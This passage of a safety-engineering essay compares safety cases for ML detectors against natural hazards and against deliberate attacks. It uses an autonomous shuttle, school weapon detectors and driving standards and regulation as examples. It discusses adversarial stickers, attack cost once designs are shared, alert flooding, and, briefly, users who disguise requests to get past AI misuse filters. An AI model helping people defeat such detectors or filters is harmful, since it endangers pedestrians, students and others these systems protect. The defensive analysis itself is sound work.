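| Ordinary | 90% | 1 in 50 million | 1.8 |
| Rain at night | 8% | 1 in 2 million | 4.0 |
| Low sun | 1.9% | 1 in 1 million | 1.9 |
| Fog | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 |

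The total is 17.7, above the claimed limit of 10. Fog causes more than half of the misses, although only one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog. The developer could remove fog from the operating conditions and stop the shuttles when it arrives. If the shuttles fail to recognise fog in a tenth of encounters in fog, fog adds 1.0 and the total falls to 8.7.

These rates are hard to establish. Supporting the figure for rain at night would take about six million such encounters without a miss, and the fleet has only 80,000 a year. Most of the evidence would have to come from simulation and from testing the camera and radar separately, so the safety case would depend on how realistic the simulator is and how rarely the two sensors fail together.

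The list of conditions will also be incomplete. According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles in use. Their example is electric scooters, which were missing from many datasets, so a detector would generally label a rider as a pedestrian.

Near misses can be used to estimate how incomplete the developer's list of hazards is. Suppose the shuttles record 200 near misses in a year, and 12 of them have causes that occurred only once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good's statistical rule estimates that 12/200, or 6 per cent, of future near misses will have causes not yet recorded. If that share doesn't shrink over time, new hazards are appearing as fast as the developer is listing them. The rule assumes that future near misses arise in the same way as past ones, which is reasonable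 for those caused by weather but not for those caused by an attacker.

### An attack case for the same shuttle

Nobody knows what share of encounters an attacker will stage, so the safety case for attacks needs a different kind of claim. The developer might claim that someone without access to the shuttle's computers would need at least $40,000 and two months to make an object that reliably hides a pedestrian from the detector, and that the operator would find the object within a day of its first use.

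In the threat model, this claim covers attackers who want either to hide a pedestrian from the detector or to make the shuttles stop for no reason. They can ride the shuttles, buy a used sensor unit and place signs, stickers or clothing along the route, but they can't change the software. People who might break into the software need a separate analysis. The model excludes someone who drives a car at a pedestrian, because no shuttle detector could prevent that. The ease of such an attack is also some evidence about motive, since a person who wants to hurt someone rarely needs to defeat a detector.

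Next, independent testers try to break the finished system. They should know the whole design, including how it combines the sensors and recognises fog, and be free to adapt their methods to it. The developer should report the successful attack that took the least effort, rather than an average, because a real attacker would use the easiest method. If the testers find nothing, the developer should record in the safety case what they tried and for how long, and reopen the case when someone publishes a better method.

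The cost of an attack depends on how many people use it. Suppose designing the object costs $40,000 and printing each copy costs $5. The average cost per copy is then

cost = 40,000/n + 5,

where n is the number of copies. A single copy costs $40,005, but with 10,000 copies the average is $9. Someone who downloads the finished design pays only the $5. A claim based on the $40,000 figure therefore holds only until the first attacker shares the design.

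That makes detecting and responding to an attack as important as making it difficult in the first place. Suppose a sticker at a busy stop hides pedestrians from the camera 50 times a day, and the radar misses one in 500 of them. The system then misses one pedestrian every ten days on average. An operator who checks every evening for places where the camera and radar disagree will probably find the sticker on the first day, after an expected 0.1 misses. With monthly checks, the expected number is about three. Even with daily checks, one day of the attack uses up the whole year's allowance of 0.1 misses, so the developer still has to make the attack difficult.

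### Which evidence the two cases can share

Some evidence supports both cases, but much of it supports only one:

| Evidence | Natural-hazard case | Attack case |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance and reaction time | Supports it | Supports it |
| Records of camera and radar disagreeing | Reveal unlisted conditions | Reveal repeated tampering |
| Failure rate in service | Main evidence | Sets no limit on an attacker |
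| Certificate for small pixel changes | Doesn't cover fog | Covers attacks within its budget |
| Tests of both sensors in bad weather | Main evidence | Don't cover objects made to defeat both |
| Tests by adaptive attackers | Reveal weaknesses but not how often they matter | Main evidence |

Safety arguments about natural artifacts and adversarial inputs can most easily share evidence about what happens after the detector gives its answer, and least easily share evidence about which inputs it will receive. A shuttle takes the same time to stop whether fog or a sticker hid the pedestrian. Developers also can't assume that a defence tested against one cause helps against the other. Adversarial training, for example, has improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on foggy ones.

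### Separate standards for accidents and attacks

The car industry deals with the two kinds of failure in separate documents. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance is inadequate, such as a camera that can't cope with glare. Its scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A second edition had reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and ISO's stated scope for that draft keeps both exclusions.

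ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) prescribes a process for managing attacks over a vehicle's whole life, but no particular technology. ISO says the standard is not legally required but is increasingly expected in practice. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, reported that work on a new edition would start in 2026, take at least three years and leave the scope unchanged. The division between the two standards will therefore probably last until at least 2029.

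Neither of those standards is specific to machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by faulty outputs from AI components. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to support a safety claim. Its published scope does not mention attacks. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, and its records list two related follow-on projects as abandoned.

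UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is the only one of the four built around the safety case. Its third edition dates from March 2023. ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) requires a security plan but leaves the details of information security to other standards. It does cover foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over other standards and says it gives criteria for judging a safety case without prescribing the case's form. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the older standard for hardware and software faults, are not enough for highly automated vehicles, and that developers should add UL 4600 and ISO 5083.

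When separate teams handle safety and security, both may leave out a sticker that hides a pedestrian from the detector. The safety team may consider it a deliberate attack, while the security team, used to protecting networks and software, may leave it out because nobody has touched either. The boundary between natural and adversarial causes is even less clear if a shop sells shirts with a pattern that defeats the detector. The customers intend no harm, and the developer could count how many people on the route wear the shirt, just as it counts foggy days. But if someone designed the pattern to defeat the detector, the shirt began as an attack.

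### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers the two kinds of failure in separate paragraphs of the same article. Paragraph 4, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from natural robustness.

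Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on failures caused by rare conditions or attacks. Developers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show how the system performs in rare conditions or under attack.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in biometrics and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

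Article 15 will not apply directly to cars even then. The act's list of product laws, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Annex I*, places the rules for approving motor vehicles in Section B. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended act applies only a handful of articles to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain later rules for vehicles. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* gives the same wording for airport security equipment, so a weapon scanner at an airport would be in a similar position.

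The amendments also treat evidence about accidents separately from evidence about attacks. A high-risk system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that Act will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provision doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the developer would still need evidence of how the system performs in fog.

### How lists of deep-learning weaknesses treat the split

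Unlike the standards, Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch start with the network's weaknesses. They list fourteen "safety concerns" in four groups: the openness of the world, the data, the network, and the way people evaluate it. Most of these concerns, such as poor labels, rare cases and changes over time, belong mainly in a natural-hazard case. One concern, brittleness, covers both kinds of failure. A network is brittle if its output changes a lot when weather, sensor noise or an attack alters the input without changing the input's meaning.

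Abrecht and colleagues open with the example of an adversarial patch that makes a car miss a stop sign. They analyse it with ISO 21448's chain of triggering condition, weakness and faulty output, even though that standard excludes cybersecurity threats. The chain describes well how the patch causes the failure, but it is a poor guide to risk because the usual next step is to estimate how often the triggering condition occurs, which here depends on an attacker's choices. They also warn that very different triggers can produce the same faulty output and need different remedies, so a shared list of weaknesses doesn't provide shared solutions.

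In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) assessed each of five weaknesses of driving networks with both a hazard analysis and a threat analysis. In the hazard analysis, they rated severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether a driver could still prevent harm). In the threat analysis, they rated impact and attack feasibility.

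The two analyses sometimes lead to different decisions. In the hazard analysis, the researchers set a safety goal for slow processing because it could keep a car from braking in time, with no chance for the driver to step in. In the threat analysis, they judged that delayed outputs were an internal problem an attacker could hardly exploit, so they accepted the risk with monitoring. A company that did only the threat analysis could have left a serious hazard in place.

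One of their ratings mixes the two ways of thinking. They rated an attack with an unfamiliar object as only moderately feasible because it is a "rare input". Rarity is a good reason to expect few accidents, but it doesn't hinder an attacker, who can carry a strange object into the road at any time. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own subjective judgements, made without incident data or a panel of experts.

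Ferreira and colleagues separate the threats more firmly in their survey of safety monitors, software that checks a running detector's output. They distinguish ordinary errors, objects from unknown classes, changed conditions and adversarial inputs, and argue that attacks need their own monitors because they are likely to fool generic ones. This agrees with the results of attacks on detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The survey's suggested defences are less convincing because they include hiding the gradient, which can conceal errors without removing them.

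### Can anyone grade an attack without a probability?

Some engineers object that an attack case can't support any claim about risk. Risk normally combines an event's severity with its likelihood, and an attack has no fixed likelihood because it depends on someone's decision, which may change in response to the defence.

The security standard replaces likelihood with attack feasibility, a rating of how easy the attack is. An assessor can consider the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires. An attack that anyone with a printer can carry out deserves more attention than one that takes a laboratory and six months, even if nobody can estimate the probability of either.

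ISO and SAE are extending this method in a new document, PAS 8475. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes its two main ideas. Targeted attack feasibility is the rating a company wants an attack to have after the company has added defences. For the shuttle, the company might find that hiding a pedestrian is currently easy and set "very difficult" as the target. Cybersecurity assurance levels specify how thorough the engineering work should be. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes a draft with basic, intermediate and advanced levels, which differ in the depth, formality and independence of the work. A high assurance level is therefore evidence of careful work but doesn't show that an attack is hard.

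Wooderson expected the document to be published in early 2026, but the July version, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), was still a draft. Targeted attack feasibility appears only in an informative annex, so companies will not have to use it.

Grading the feasibility of attacks is better than ignoring them or inventing a probability for them, but it has serious weaknesses. "Medium" feasibility is only a rank, so a developer can't add it to a failure rate or show that two "medium" attacks are worse than one "high" one. The rating can also become outdated as soon as someone publishes software that automates the difficult part. Feasibility also leaves out motive. Covering a camera with tape is very easy, yet few people may bother, while a hostile government may spend years on something very difficult. Assessors can grade motive separately, using past crimes and the gain an attacker could expect,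 but a new product often has little history.

The objection also partly applies to natural hazards, because a precise-looking failure rate can leave out a cause nobody has thought of, such as the moon at Thule.

### One case, two linked cases, or the likelier threat first

A single safety case covering both natural artifacts and adversarial inputs has two advantages. The harm to a pedestrian is the same whether fog or an adversarial sticker caused the error, and one team looking at the whole system is less likely to miss the sticker than two departments working separately. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend a joint process for this reason, with one description of the system and parallel analyses of hazards and threats.

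A combined safety case may tempt people to merge the rates of natural misses and successful attacks into a single figure. In the shuttle example, natural misses come to 8.7 per 100 million encounters and the limit is 10, which leaves 1.3 for attacks. At a million encounters a year, the fleet could allow one successful attack every 77 years. If half of all attempts succeed, one attempt every 38 years would use up that allowance. No developer could honestly promise so few attempts. The claim of one miss in 10 million therefore holds only if almost nobody attacks, and a single overall figure would hide that condition.

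Separate safety cases also let engineers publish and revise each one as its evidence requires. Safety engineers can publish failure rates, but security engineers may have to keep the details of a working attack secret until someone fixes the vulnerability. The attack case may need revising within days of a new discovery, while the natural-hazard case depends on evidence that builds up over years.

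A third option is to concentrate on whichever threat is more likely. This is sensible for a small organisation, and it resembles Goodfellow's proposal to weight errors by how often attackers are present. It becomes risky when people treat a low priority as permanent, because a detector with no attackers in its first year may face many after someone posts a video showing how to fool it.

Two linked safety cases seem the best choice for most high-stakes detectors, with more work going into the case for the likelier threat. Both should use the same description of the system, and each should state which of its assumptions the other must support. The shuttle's natural-hazard case, for example, assumes that nobody has tampered with the sensors. Any change to the detector should prompt a review of both cases. Someone also has to be responsible for hazards that could fall under either case, such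 as stickers and patterned shirts. UL 4600 could provide a framework for both cases, since it requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and already includes physical attacks.

### When a remedy for accidents helps an attacker

Linked safety cases are most valuable when a change improves one and damages the other. Suppose a school lowers its gun detector's threshold to miss fewer partly hidden guns, and alerts rise from two an hour to six. A reviewer who needs two minutes per alert can handle 30 an hour, so the natural-hazard case looks better.

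The lower threshold also makes it easier to cause false alerts on purpose. If students discover that holding an umbrella in a certain way sets off the detector, a few of them could trigger 60 alerts an hour. The backlog would then grow by 30 an hour. After two hours, 60 alerts would be waiting, and the reviewer would see a new alert about a real gun two hours late.

The school could add reviewers when a queue forms, or group repeated alerts from the same camera. Grouping would work well when the software keeps mistaking a coat rack for a gunman, but an attacker could take advantage of it by setting off a camera with an umbrella and then walking past it with a gun. Reviewing the alerts with the highest confidence scores first has a similar flaw, since attackers can sometimes raise those scores. The school needs to test any such rule against people trying to exploit it.

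Software updates create the opposite conflict. Security staff want to fix a known weakness within days, but the natural-hazard case relies on a record that, strictly speaking, starts again with every new version. The shuttle's operator could install the fix at once and lower the speed limit until the new version passes the tests for rain, glare and darkness. The lower speed would give the detector more time to find a pedestrian.

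### Which case should lead

The answer can differ between misses and false alarms, even for the same detector:

| Detector | Main cause of misses | Main cause of false alarms | Case that should lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile early warning | Jamming or concealment by an enemy | Natural artifacts | Natural hazards for false alarms, attacks for misses |
| School weapon detection | People hiding weapons; poor camera views | Everyday objects | Natural hazards for false alarms, attacks for misses |
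| Driving | Weather, glare and unusual objects | Harmless objects and reflections | Natural hazards |
| Medical imaging | Unusual patients, faint disease and new scanners | Harmless features that resemble disease | Natural hazards |
| Misuse filters for AI models | Users who disguise requests | Innocent requests that look harmful | Attacks |

These judgements apply to typical conditions, and a particular system may differ. For missile warning, the known false alarms came from natural artifacts and faulty equipment. But an enemy has a strong incentive to hide a real launch, so years without a missed missile are very weak evidence of how the system would perform in an attack.

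A similar division applies to school weapon detectors, but the attackers need far less skill. A student can defeat a camera-based detector by keeping a pistol in a bag until the last moment, without knowing anything about neural networks. Tests in which staff carry guns openly past the cameras would therefore overstate the protection. The attack case should start with people who hide weapons in ordinary ways before considering clothing patterns computed to fool the detector.

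Every vehicle fleet encounters bad weather and odd objects, but few people gain anything by making a stranger's car crash. The crashes involving Uber's and Tesla's software raised questions about design and visibility, not sabotage. Attacks still matter because one easy attack could work on thousands of cars that share the same software. A fleet operator should give attacks more weight as the fleet grows, because the possible harm and the publicity an attacker could gain also grow.

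For hospitals, the greatest risk usually comes from a new scanner or a group of patients who were rare in the training data. Deliberately altered scans could become a larger part of the risk, even with the same detector, if an insurer began to pay claims on the detector's output alone, because people would then have a new reason to alter scans to support false claims.

Misuse filters, which screen requests to AI models for harmful content, are at the other extreme because some users try to get past them from the first day. Each attempt takes almost no money or effort, and these users can share whatever works. The share of harmful requests that a filter catches in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of how well it stops a determined user. Its false alarms come mostly from innocent people, such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose, and the developer can measure those from ordinary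 traffic.
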